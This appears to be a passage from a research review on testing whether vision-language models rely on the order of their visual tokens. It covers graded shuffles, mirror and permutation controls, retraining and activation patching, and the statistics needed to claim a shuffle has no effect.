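Performance can stay flat across a graded series because the task doesn't require order at any scale. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP and similar models. They cut captions into groups of three words, then either rearranged the groups or shuffled the words inside each group. They also cut images into four rows, four columns or nine patches and rearranged those before encoding. Most models did almost as well at finding the right image or caption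 after any of these changes. The researchers concluded that the retrieval task rewards models that ignore order, and built new tests in which the right answer depends on order.

### What exists for visual tokens

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a local-to-global series of shuffles to the visual tokens entering a language model. The usual design is still a single full shuffle, as in the 2025 test by Qi and colleagues and in *TIVS* (November 2026). Lee and colleagues varied the scale of the shuffle, but only when rearranging pixels before the encoder. *VidLaDA* (2026) grouped the 256 visual tokens with the largest norms and moved the group from the start of the sequence towards the end, which varies the position of those tokens rather than the scale of a shuffle.

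*ORDO* (2026) compared two scales of shuffling in video. Shuffling or reversing all frames lowered scores on TOMATO, a benchmark that includes questions about motion, by about 9 points for ordinary models and 24 to 30 points for models trained to use frame order. Keeping frames together in pairs while shuffling the pairs recovered only 1.4 to 1.5 points, so most of the loss came from order across longer stretches of the clip.

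The closest match for still images is *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026), which shuffled tokens at the language model's input either across the whole image or only within the outline of one object. The models had to draw a box around that object or list the objects in the picture. The scores are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Shuffle | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
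|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the box | None | 35.34 | 46.98 | 72.64 |
| | Within the object | 35.30 | 45.20 | 37.70 |
| | Whole image | 1.90 | 0.30 | 4.70 |
| List the objects | None | 58.10 | 65.30 | 83.30 |
| | Within the object | 58.44 | 65.21 | 83.15 |
| | Whole image | 62.42 | 67.04 | 81.19 |

The full shuffle almost eliminated LLaVA's ability to locate an object but slightly improved its ability to name one. A benchmark that tested only object naming would have made the model appear insensitive to token order.

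Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the model treats an object's tokens as a container and reads off its outer edges, so the arrangement of tokens within it doesn't matter. Another of their experiments supports this. When they copied object tokens into a ring around the object, the predicted boxes grew to match. They describe the loss from shuffling within the object as slight, which is true of LLaVA, but InternVL3.5 lost nearly half its score. InternVL3.5 receives a thumbnail as well as detailed tiles, and a shuffle that mixed the object's tokens between those views would do more than rearrange the object's interior.

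The two shuffles also differ in how many tokens they move. An average object covered about 46 of LLaVA's 576 tokens (8 percent), while the full shuffle could move all of them. Scattering 46 randomly chosen tokens across the image would show how much of the gap comes from distance and how much from the number of tokens moved. The steps defined above avoid most of this problem because every token takes part in every step.

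### What each step predicts

A graded series is most useful when the experimenter writes down the expected result for each kind of question beforehand. The table assumes that the language model infers the image's layout from the visual tokens' places in the sequence and their position IDs.

| Step | Left–right | Up–down | Counting | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | Little loss | No loss | Little loss | Some loss, most for small print |
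| Runs of 16, within rows | Large loss | Little or no loss | Objects smear sideways | Large loss |
| Whole columns | Large loss | No loss | Wide objects split | Large loss |
| 4 × 4 windows | Loss only for close objects | Loss only for close objects | Small objects lose their shape but stay in place | Large loss |
| 4 × 4 blocks | Large loss | Large loss | Objects inside a block survive | Short words inside a block survive |
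| Whole rows | No loss | Large loss | Tall objects split | Single-row lines survive out of sequence |
| Full shuffle | Large loss | Large loss | Objects scatter | Large loss |

If the model relies on the encoder position code instead, left–right and up–down answers should stay accurate at every step. The counting column is the least certain. Shuffling might cause a model that groups neighbouring tokens into objects to count the scattered pieces of one dog as several dogs, but it might not affect a model that recognises each dog from the tokens' contents.

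The table's most useful comparisons are between steps that move tokens equally far. Shuffling whole rows and shuffling all tokens both displace tokens by 192 sequence positions and 8 rows, but only the full shuffle changes their columns. If left–right accuracy falls just as much when whole rows move, the drop can't be due to lost column order. Similarly, shuffling within each row and shuffling whole columns both move tokens by 8 positions, but the within-row shuffle separates almost all tokens from their lower neighbours, while the column shuffle keeps them all together. Mirrors and half-grid shifts allow even closer matches.

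Charts are a good place to try graded perturbations. When Lee and colleagues fully shuffled the tokens, LLaVA-OneVision fell from 93.52 to 58.26 percent on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, and LLaVA-NeXT fell from 66.06 to 34.55. On MMVP's photographs, neither model's score changed by more than 1.33 points. The chart losses could come from letters out of order within a label or from labels separated from their bars. Swapping neighbouring tokens disturbs the letters but leaves each label beside its bar. Moving 4 × 4 blocks of tokens, each 56 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5, keeps short labels readable but puts them in the wrong part of the chart.

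## Telling lost order from unfamiliar input

A full shuffle lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on ChartQA by 35 points. The model may have relied on the order, since the shuffle separates labels from their bars. But its training never included a chart whose tokens arrive in random order, with position IDs that contradict the encoder position code. A network can fail on such input even if it made little use of the order before, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

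The problem arises only when accuracy falls. Unfamiliar input can explain a loss, but it can't easily explain why a model loses nothing.

### Scoring the answer that the new order predicts

Experimenters can score each answer twice, once against the original label and once against the label that the changed order implies. If an edit reverses a layout, a model that relies on that layout should make one particular mistake, such as answering "right" where the correct answer was "left". A model that the edit merely confuses should spread its mistakes over all the options. Accuracy on the original labels doesn't separate these two cases because it counts all wrong answers the same.

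Rahman used this two-label scoring on videos. The frames ran backwards, but each frame kept the position ID of its place in the forward clip, so frame order indicated one direction of time and the IDs indicated the other. The TVBench questions asked which way an object moved and had four options, each combining up or down with left or right. Playing a clip backwards reverses both parts of the answer, so two options match neither label, and guessing would match each label 25 percent of the time.

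| Model | Coherent backwards video: reversed event | Conflict: reversed event | Conflict: forward event | Conflict: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

In the conflict condition, the frames ran backwards but their IDs kept the forward order. Qwen3-VL-4B gave the reversed answer 61 percent of the time, so it followed the frames as they arrived. Its score against the original labels fell from 0.47 on the ordinary clips to 0.06, which would look like a collapse if reported alone. Molmo2-4B gave the forward answer 62 percent of the time, so it followed the IDs.

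The coherent backwards video is an essential control. Its frames also run backwards, but they take the position IDs of their new places, so frames and IDs agree. Without this control, Molmo2's forward answers could mean that the model can't process reversed motion, or that it always defaults to the usual direction of events. But Molmo2-4B reported the reversed event on 65 percent of the coherent backwards clips. Only the position IDs differ between the two runs, so they must have caused the change in answers.

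The control is also the right baseline for measuring the disruption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 0.38 on the ordinary clips but 0.79 on the same clips played backwards. Rahman attributes this to the synthetic videos, in which objects slow down through friction. The 8B model appears to judge direction from the last frames, and reversing a clip puts more of the motion there. The conflict therefore seems to help this model when compared with the ordinary clips, but its score is 14 points lower than on the coherent backwards clips, and 11 of those points went to options that match neither label. So the contradictory IDs somewhat disrupt even a model that clearly follows the frames.

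This test is not very informative for questions the models can barely answer even when frames and IDs agree. Another TVBench task, for example, asks which of two actions came first or last. On coherent backwards clips, the Qwen3-VL models chose the reversed answer only 57 and 55 percent of the time. That is so close to the 50 percent expected from guessing that we can learn little from their answers when frames and IDs disagree.

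A bias toward the usual order of events can also look like reliance on position IDs. Rahman tested seven models on 95 TempCompass clips that were already reversed, without editing the models' internals. For six of the models, 59 to 75 percent of the errors matched the answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance. The models described a reversed construction time-lapse, which looks like a demolition, as construction. Symmetric events, such as an object crossing the frame, largely avoid this bias.

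Questions that a single frame can answer shift the score in the same direction, because a frame looks the same whichever way the clip runs. On TempCompass questions about changing attributes, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the forward answer 23 points more often than the reversed one. Rahman then kept only the 71 questions that the model had answered correctly from the whole clip but not from one frame. On these, the reversed answer led by 1 point, with an interval from −21 to 23. For Molmo2-4B, the same filter increased the forward answer's lead from 96 points to 100.

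Two-label scoring also works with a single image if the edit mirrors the token grid. Suppose we reverse every row of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before they enter the language model, and assign position IDs according to the new order. For a cup on the left of the image, the position information from the vision encoder still indicates left, while the tokens' places in the sequence and their position IDs indicate right.

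| Result on left–right questions | Reading |
|---|---|
| Mostly the original answer | The encoder position code, or another cue in the tokens, determines the answer |
| Mostly the mirrored answer | The seats or IDs determine it |
| Both scores near chance | The contradiction disrupts the model |

The counterpart of the backwards video is an image that has actually been flipped, because its tokens, sequence slots and position IDs all agree. A model's answers when these conflict can be interpreted only if it answers correctly on the flipped images.

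This experiment would help explain LLaVA-1.5's sharp drop on the synthetic 2DS benchmark. A random shuffle scatters each object's tokens, so researchers can rarely predict a specific wrong answer. Mirroring the token order lets them predict one, which would show whether the model reads location from the sequence or is only disrupted by the contradiction.

### Comparing a mirror with other permutations

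A predicted answer is weaker evidence when there are only two options, because a model that answers "left" can change only to "right", whatever the reason for the change. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's column numbers, the share of CV-Bench left–right answers that matched those for an actually flipped image rose from 6.3–19.8 percent to 84.3–93.2 percent. This suggests that the models use the encoder's position code to tell left from right, but anything else that changed their answers could also have raised the share.

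They therefore tried edits of the same code that don't mirror it. A half-grid shift moves every column number by half the width of the image, which swaps the left and right halves but keeps the order of the columns within each half. The shift changed 77.6 to 84.0 percent of the answers that had been correct on both the original and the flipped image, compared with 83.3 to 95.4 percent for the mirror. An edit that doesn't mirror the code can therefore produce most of the mirror's apparent success.

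The shift isn't a neutral control, though, because it reverses the order of two objects on opposite sides of the midline, just as a mirror does. Cui and colleagues located the two objects in each question to check whether this explains the shift's effect. In three of four models, the shift changed more answers when it reversed the objects' order than when it preserved it. In the fourth, InternVL3-2B, it changed 82.6 percent of answers when it reversed the order and 96.8 percent when it preserved it, so disruption must explain much of the effect there.

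Random permutations of the columns give a cleaner comparison. A random permutation reverses the order of two objects in different columns with probability one half. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random permutations changed half as many answers as the mirror did. This would be expected if the model follows the objects' order, but also if the permutation disrupts the model and it then guesses between two options.

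Experimenters can separate these explanations by grouping the permutations according to whether they keep or reverse the order of the two objects. Both groups come from the same random process and disturb the code about equally, but only the order-reversing permutations should change the answer of a model that follows the objects' order.

| Model | Order kept: answers changed | Order reversed: answers changed | Difference in points (interval) | Mirror |
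|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.1% | 61.0% | 18.9 (8.7–28.8) | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 62.2% | 31.0 (23.4–38.8) | 96.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 43.5% | 69.6% | 26.1 (16.9–34.9) | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.6% | 44.6% | 28.0 (20.7–35.2) | 93.6% |

The difference of 18.9 to 31.0 points is evidence that the answers follow the objects' order in the code. The kept-order column directly estimates the disruption, which is large in every model. Cui and colleagues chose this split after seeing the main results. It also leaves open whether the models respond to the objects' order or only to which side of the picture the first object ends up on. The split is still much better evidence than the mirror's 84 to 96 percent, most of which would look the same under either explanation.

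A token-order experiment can use the same split without extra runs. When whole columns of visual tokens move, the experimenter knows for each question whether the two objects changed places. If accuracy falls equally whether or not they did, the model isn't responding to the objects' order. A full shuffle doesn't allow this comparison because the objects no longer occupy recognisable places.

### Why four options help

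What'sUp asks whether an object is to the left of, to the right of, on or under another. If an edit exchanges left and right, the answer "left" should become "right". If it only disrupts the model, some answers should become "on" or "under".

The encoder's width mirror changed all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's left–right answers in the group that had been correct on both versions of the image. Of these answers, 72.1 percent moved to the opposite side and 27.9 percent became "on" or "under". On a two-option benchmark, all of these changes would have counted as reversals.

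A simple correction gives a rough estimate of the directional part. Let $m$ be the share of answers that move to the opposite side and $o$ the share that move to either of the other two options. If disrupted answers fall equally on the three wrong options, then $o/2$ of them land on the opposite side by accident, which leaves

$$m-\frac{o}{2}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corrected share is 72.1 − 13.95, or about 58 percent. For InternVL3-2B, 94.9 percent of answers moved to the opposite side and 4.1 percent moved elsewhere, so the corrected share is 94.9 − 2.05, or about 93 percent. The correction is impossible with only two options because there is no $o$ to measure.

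The random permutations can be used to check the assumption of equal shares. In the Qwen models, 3 to 39 percent of the answers changed by these permutations moved to the opposite side, mostly below the one in three expected by chance, so the correction probably subtracts too much. In InternVL3-2B the figure was 40 to 84 percent, so the correction subtracts too little.

Even with four answer options, a mirror isn't the only rearrangement that moves answers to the opposite side. Of the answers that the half-grid shift changed, between 67 and 97 percent moved to the opposite side, about the same range as for the mirror. An orderly rearrangement that swaps the two halves can apparently produce the opposite answer without reversing the order within either half.

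Coincidental matches are even less likely with open-ended answers. Cui and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5-VL models to read single printed words while the encoder's width code was mirrored. Accuracy fell to zero, but 32 to 34 percent of the readings began with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, compared with 3 to 4 percent for a control word. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the edit had destroyed the text.

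A similar pattern appeared when the models drew a box around an object that a phrase described, such as a person on the left. Under the mirror edit, 57.3 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes matched the box it drew for the flipped image, compared with 3.8 percent without the edit. About a third of the boxes matched none of the expected places, so this experiment also measures both the direction of the change and the damage from the edit.

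### Training on shuffled tokens

Another remedy is to train the model on shuffled tokens so that they are familiar. If it still does worse on them than a comparable model does on raster-ordered tokens, unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

The idea comes from tests of which pixels matter to an image classifier. Researchers used to delete the pixels that a method ranked as important and measure how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that a classifier might fail simply because it had never seen images with so many pixels missing. They proposed remove-and-retrain, which deletes the pixels from both training and test images and trains a new classifier from scratch.

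Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

The same calculation works for token order. Let the first subscript of $A$ give the order used in training and the second the order used in testing, with $R$ for raster and $S$ for shuffled. Then

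$$A_{RR}-A_{RS}=(A_{RR}-A_{SS})+(A_{SS}-A_{RS}).$$

The left side is the loss that an ordinary shuffle experiment measures. The first term on the right is the loss that remains after training, and the second is the loss that training removes. In Hooker and colleagues' pixel figures, 13.15 points of a 76.18-point drop remain after training and 63.03 disappear. More than four-fifths of the drop therefore didn't reflect information missing from the images.

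O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied this logic to word order. They trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, with a separate model for each way of altering the context. Each model predicted up to 512 tokens of normal text that followed 512 altered ones. They then compared its prediction loss $\ell$ with that of a model given the intact context and one given no extra context:

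$$\text{share removed}=\frac{\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{intact}}}{\ell_{\text{none}}-\ell_{\text{intact}}}.$$

This resembles the share of the image's benefit lost to shuffling, but every term comes from a model trained for its own condition.

| Change to the earlier text | Share removed, next 256 tokens | Share removed, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
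| Groups of three words shuffled across the text | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Groups of three shuffled within sentences | 16% | 35% |
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |

Word order therefore carries information that even a model accustomed to shuffled text can't recover. But the percentages are shares of a small benefit, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only about 4 percent.

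Yuksekgonul and colleagues later based their caption shuffles largely on this set, but applied them to trained models without retraining. Most models' image retrieval performance dropped only slightly, so the result could be interpreted without retraining. If performance had dropped sharply, the experiment couldn't have shown whether the cause was lost word order or unfamiliar input.

### What the retrained model can't show

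The retrained model isn't the model under study. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) raises this objection to remove-and-retrain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge it but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall, because the new model may have found the same information elsewhere. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the attainable accuracy in terms of the mutual information between the altered data and the correct labels, or how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is a property of the data and doesn't depend on which parts the original model used.

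Training on shuffled tokens has a serious limitation as a control for visual tokens. Each token usually carries some information from the encoder about its location in the image, so a model trained on shuffled tokens can learn to rely on that information even if the original model relied on the tokens' places in the sequence and their position IDs. A small drop in performance after training would then show that a model can do without token order, but not that the original model ignored it.

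Training a model on shuffled input doesn't guarantee that it will lack order information. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that language models trained on shuffled text still contain information about word order, which simple tests can detect. A vision-language model is even less likely to lack order information because of the encoder's position code.

The closest published case for vision-language models appears to be *Directed-Tokens* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which shuffled image patches and trained a LLaVA-style model to recover their original order with help from a description of the image. The aim was to improve the model's use of images. Because the training rewards the model for recovering order, it can't serve as a control for lost order.

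A proper control would train three copies of the same model for the same number of steps.

| Order of visual tokens in training and testing | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Raster order | Measures the effect of the additional training |
| One fixed permutation for every image | Tests whether the training is long enough to learn a new order |
| A new random permutation each time an image appears | Measures accuracy when seats no longer indicate location |

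The fixed permutation is important because it removes no information. Each position in the sequence still corresponds to one place in the image, though not the usual one. If the copy trained with this permutation doesn't return to the raster-order score, the training was probably too short, and the drop in the randomly shuffled copy's score can't be attributed to lost order.

The shuffle should move each token together with its ID, so that the token keeps usable information about its location. The encoder and projector should stay frozen. Otherwise they could learn to put more location information into each token, and the experiment would change the tokens' contents as well as their order.

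Compute is the main practical obstacle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that remove-and-retrain needs a full training run for every point on the curve, which has limited it to small-scale use. Brief fine-tuning would take less compute than training from scratch, and the fixed-permutation copy would show whether the fine-tuning was too brief.

A variant that needs less compute is to train one model on a mixture of intact and shuffled inputs, then test it on both. The two scores then come from the same weights, and neither kind of input is unfamiliar. But the mixture may teach the model to rely less on token order, so a small difference between the scores would be weak evidence about how much the released model relies on it.

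### Restoring the clean activations

The last remedy does not change the model's weights. *Activation patching* replaces hidden states in the shuffled run with those from an intact run, as in the earlier PerceptionLM test. If accuracy returns, the intact states were enough to reverse the effect of shuffling.

Rahman compared this with correcting only the position IDs of shuffled video frames. The table gives the share of the shuffle's damage that each repair removed on TempCompass.

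| Repair | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position IDs only | 99% | 33% | 29% |
| Visual hidden states in all layers | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Visual hidden states in the second half of the layers | 81% | 64% | 74% |

In Qwen3-VL, restoring the hidden states removed 96 to 100 percent of the damage. Correcting the IDs removed only 29 to 33 percent, because new IDs can't undo the effect of the causal mask on the shuffled frames.

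Putting the clean states back in their original positions gives the model the right order and familiar input at the same time. Near-complete recovery is therefore almost certain in advance, whether lost order or unfamiliar input caused the damage. The 96 to 100 percent recovery does not show that lost order caused nearly all of it.

Rahman's written method seems to describe giving each frame its own clean state while leaving it in its shuffled position. In PerceptionLM, that would change nothing at the input to the first layer, because the encoder processes frames separately. But patching there restored the model exactly to its baseline, so the patch must have returned the states to their original order.

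The partial repairs are more informative because their outcome isn't fixed in advance. Restoring clean visual states from the middle of the network onwards removed 64 to 81 percent of the damage in the three models above. In Molmo2 O-7B it removed only 13 percent, so most of the effect had apparently spread beyond the visual tokens by that point, as in PerceptionLM 3B.

Damage from position IDs behaves differently. Rahman kept the frames in order but reversed their position IDs, which lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 0.703 to 0.655. Installing exact clean states at the input to layer 3 left the score at 0.655, because the later layers still applied the reversed IDs, which was enough to cause the full loss.

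A simple classifier trained on the hidden states points to the same layers. It identified a frame's place in the clip 27 percent of the time at the input to layer 3 and 84 percent of the time by layer 20. With reversed IDs, it reached only 18 percent at layer 20, even when the states entering layer 3 were clean. The model therefore builds much of its information about frame position in its middle layers, and clean early states don't prevent reversed IDs from disrupting it.

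These results show where a repair works, but not whether the original loss came from missing order or unfamiliar input. Rahman notes that patching also can't show whether a model follows the frames or their IDs in the reversal conflict.

Patching can distinguish damage from the use of order if the experimenter predicts a specific new answer. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one, identified by its position relative to another. They then replaced the hidden state of the final token with the one from a different picture and question.

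In their example, the correct answer for the first picture is red, the colour of its leftmost square. The second question is about the third square in the second picture, which is black. If the transferred state encodes a colour, the answer should become black. If it encodes a position, the answer should become blue, the colour of the third square in the first picture.

Replacing the state in layers 0 to 19 left the answer at red. Replacing it in layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to blue, and replacing it from layer 23 onwards changed the answer to black. Blue is not the correct answer to either original question, so there is no particular reason to expect it from a model that was merely disrupted.

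## Random seeds, noise and claims of no effect

The score after a shuffle depends partly on chance. A different sample of questions or a different random permutation would have given a different score, and some systems give different answers to exactly the same input. To claim that a model ignores token order, the experimenter has to show that the drop in score would be small even after allowing for this variation. A drop of 0.20 points, like LLaVA-1.5's on POPE, doesn't show that by itself.

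### One permutation for all images, or a new one for each

Let $d_{ip}$ be the loss on question $i$ under permutation $p$. It is 1 if the model answers correctly in raster order and wrongly after the shuffle, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if nothing changes. The loss splits into four parts:

$$d_{ip} = \delta + a_i + b_p + e_{ip}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average loss over all questions and permutations, the quantity the experimenter wants to know. The term $a_i$ is how much larger the loss is on question $i$ than on the average question, and $b_p$ is how much larger it is under permutation $p$ than under the average permutation. The remainder $e_{ip}$ includes run-to-run noise and cases where a permutation happens to damage one image in particular.

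Suppose there are $n$ questions, each about a different image, and $K$ permutations per question. If the four parts vary independently, the measured loss has this variance:

| Permutations | Variance of the average loss |
|---|---|
| The same $K$ for every image | $\sigma_a^2/n + \sigma_b^2/K + \sigma_e^2/(nK)$ |
| $K$ new ones for each image | $\sigma_a^2/n + \sigma_b^2/(nK) + \sigma_e^2/(nK)$ |

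Only the middle term differs. If the harm varies between permutations with a standard deviation of one point, a single shared permutation adds a standard error of one point, whether the benchmark has 650 questions or 65,000. Using three shared permutations reduces this to 0.58 points, and using a new permutation for each of 650 images reduces it to 0.04.

A full shuffle of 576 tokens destroys nearly all structure whichever permutation is drawn, so $\sigma_b$ is probably small. $\sigma_b$ matters more for coarse shuffles. The four quarters of an image have only 24 arrangements, and one of them is raster order. An experimenter who draws that one and applies it to every image will find no effect.

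New permutations are therefore the better default. They also suit the Qwen models, where one permutation can't fit images of different sizes. Each question should still get the same permutation in every condition, so that the order-and-ID, order-only and ID-only runs differ only in what moved.

A mirror or a reversal is deterministic, so it needs no permutation seeds. Rahman notes that the intervals for reversed clips reflect only the uncertainty from sampling questions. Those intervals also apply only to that one arrangement. A model that remains accurate under a mirror may still fail on a random shuffle.

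### How many seeds studies use

Rahman ran the main shuffled conditions with three seeds and drew a new permutation for each question. The largest standard deviation across seeds was 0.012, and doubling it gave the 2.5-point threshold for noise.

That threshold suits a comparison between one shuffled run and the unshuffled baseline. The difference between two shuffled runs with separate permutations varies more, so the same calculation gives a threshold of 3.5 points. For two averages over three seeds each, the threshold is 2.0 points.

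Three seeds also give a very rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the observed value. Rahman's observed standard deviations on TempCompass range from 0.0004 for one condition to 0.0118 for another, and much of that difference may be due to chance.

There is a ceiling that requires no seeds. If question $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a correct answer under a random permutation, its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/4. With a new permutation for each question, the standard deviation of the accuracy across seeds is therefore at most

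$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The maximum for TempCompass's 1,580 questions is 0.0126. The observed 0.0118 is probably an overestimate, because a value that close to the maximum would require nearly every answer to have about a 50% chance of being correct. For a benchmark of 300 questions, the maximum is 0.029.

Results from a single random draw can be misleading on small tasks. On TVBench's 232 questions about direction of movement, Rahman's earlier runs used separate permutations for each condition and ranked some conditions in the wrong order. With three seeds and matched permutations, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.9 percent in the order-only condition and 19.1 percent in the usual shuffle. The 8B model scored nearly the same in both, at 8.0 and 8.3 percent.

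Matching can also reveal differences smaller than the noise threshold. In all seven matched draws, Molmo2 scored higher on TVBench with the ID-only shuffle than with the usual shuffle, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. If the two shuffles were equally harmful, all seven differences would have the same sign only 1 time in 64. This makes luck in the permutations an unlikely explanation, but all the draws used the same questions, so the difference could still depend on which questions were chosen.

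Schaumlöffel and colleagues also used three seeds, both for shuffling tokens and for replacing randomly chosen tokens with an average, and ten for copying object tokens into the surrounding area. The share of objects that LLaVA-1.5 7B named after a full shuffle had a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points across seeds. The choice of 2,248 objects adds a standard error of about 1.0 point, so the variation across seeds alone understates the uncertainty.

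Viswanathan and colleagues' graded curve for text covers one prompt, and each point on it comes from a single random permutation of the prompt's blocks at that level of shuffling.

### Repeating the run without reordering

If a model sometimes changes its answer to identical input, some of the changes after a shuffle are not caused by order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured this with a same-ordering control. Their audit, Facet-Probe, covers 18 models and reorders whole items such as answer options, passages and images, rather than visual tokens. They ask each question in six orders and count a flip if any two answers differ. For the control, they ask the same question six times in one order.

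| Questions | Model | One order, six times | Six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA (sets of medical images) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% |
| MedXpertQA (medical text passages) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

On medical images, Flash gave inconsistent answers to 14 percent of the questions when the image order changed and to 10 percent when it stayed the same. Without that control, the full 14 percent would look like sensitivity to image order. The excess is four points, and with 195 questions its standard error is about three points if we treat the two rates as separate samples. Pro's excess of seven points is clearer evidence of sensitivity to order.

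Paruchuri and colleagues made these calls at temperature 0, which should make the model choose its most probable token every time. Commercial services can still produce varying outputs at this setting because of processes users can't see. The control covers only the two Gemini models, so the other 16 models' flip rates include an unknown amount of this noise.

Both columns have to use the same number of runs, because more runs give more chances to find a disagreement. On questions where a model gives a minority answer 10 percent of the time, two runs disagree in 18 percent of cases, while six runs include at least one disagreement in 47 percent.

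By the same arithmetic, a few orderings miss many unstable questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a text model's sensitivity to option order, two random orderings exposed 56 percent of the unstable five-option questions and four exposed 92 percent. Even four orderings can make an unstable question look stable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that about one in ten questions with the same answer across one set of four option orders changed answer on another set.

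Noise between identical runs is easier to eliminate when the experimenter runs an open model locally and reads the answer from its logits. Cui and colleagues reran the original order before each of their permutation controls and reproduced every prediction. One repeat is enough when it reproduces every prediction. It should use the same batch size and hardware as the main experiment, since changing either can alter rounding.

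Answers that don't change when a run is repeated may still not be robust. Two options can have almost equal scores in every identical run, so any small disturbance can change which one wins. Applying an off-axis mirror or swapping a few neighbouring tokens gives a better idea of how often that happens.

### A one-point drop, worked through

Suppose a model answers 650 two-option questions with the visual tokens in raster order, then answers them again with the tokens shuffled. Forty correct answers become wrong and 33 wrong answers become correct.

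| | Correct after shuffle | Wrong after shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in raster order** | unchanged | 40 |
| **Wrong in raster order** | 33 | unchanged |

Shuffling changes 73 of the 650 answers, a flip rate of 11.2 percent. Accuracy falls by only 7/650, or 1.1 points, because most of those changes cancel out in the accuracy score.

The standard error depends on the changed answers. If $b$ answers become wrong and $c$ become correct, it is

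$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{72.9}}{650} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

This calculation relies on both runs using the same questions. If the experimenter treated the runs as separate samples, the standard error at around 75 percent accuracy would be 2.4 points, because it would include differences in question difficulty that affect both runs equally.

The 90 percent interval for the drop is $1.1 \pm 1.645 \times 1.3$, or about −1.1 to 3.2 points. It includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown that shuffling lowers accuracy. McNemar's test, which uses only the 73 changed answers, leads to the same conclusion. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 33 would occur about 48 percent of the time.

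The interval also includes a loss of three points, so the experiment hasn't shown that order is unimportant either. The result can accurately be described as "no significant difference" but not as "no effect".

When the drop is small, its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$, where $f$ is the flip rate. A low flip rate is therefore better evidence of no effect than a small drop. If only 1 percent of the 650 answers had changed, the standard error would be 0.4 points. In *TIVS*, shuffling changed 4.69 percent of the answers to 192 POPE questions, so the standard error for a single permutation is about 1.6 points, nine times the reported change in accuracy.

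A *paired bootstrap* produces the interval without a formula. It repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original set, with replacement, and keeps both answers to each question together:

```
loss[i] = correct in raster order - correct after shuffle

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 650 questions with replacement
    store the mean of their losses

interval = 5th to 95th percentile of the stored means
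```

If each question has several permutations, the experimenter should average its losses first or keep them together in each draw, as Cui and colleagues did. Treating three shuffled answers to one question as three separate questions can make an interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a control that pooled three shuffle seeds. Questions about the same image should stay together too.

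When all images share a single permutation, the bootstrap can't account for the luck of that draw. Every resampled set contains the same permutation, so the interval doesn't reflect $\sigma_b$. This is another reason to give each image its own permutation.

### Setting a margin before the run

To claim that shuffling has no important effect, the experimenter needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest change that counts as unimportant. With a margin of 2 points, the claim holds only if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −2 and 2. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a loss of 2 points or more and one against a gain of that size. The interval of −1.1 to 3.2 fails because its upper end is above 2.

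The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could see that the interval ends at 3.2, pick a margin of 3.5 and claim no effect. The score without image content is a sensible basis for the choice. Two points are about 5 percent of what the image added to LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE, but a third of what it added on ScienceQA.

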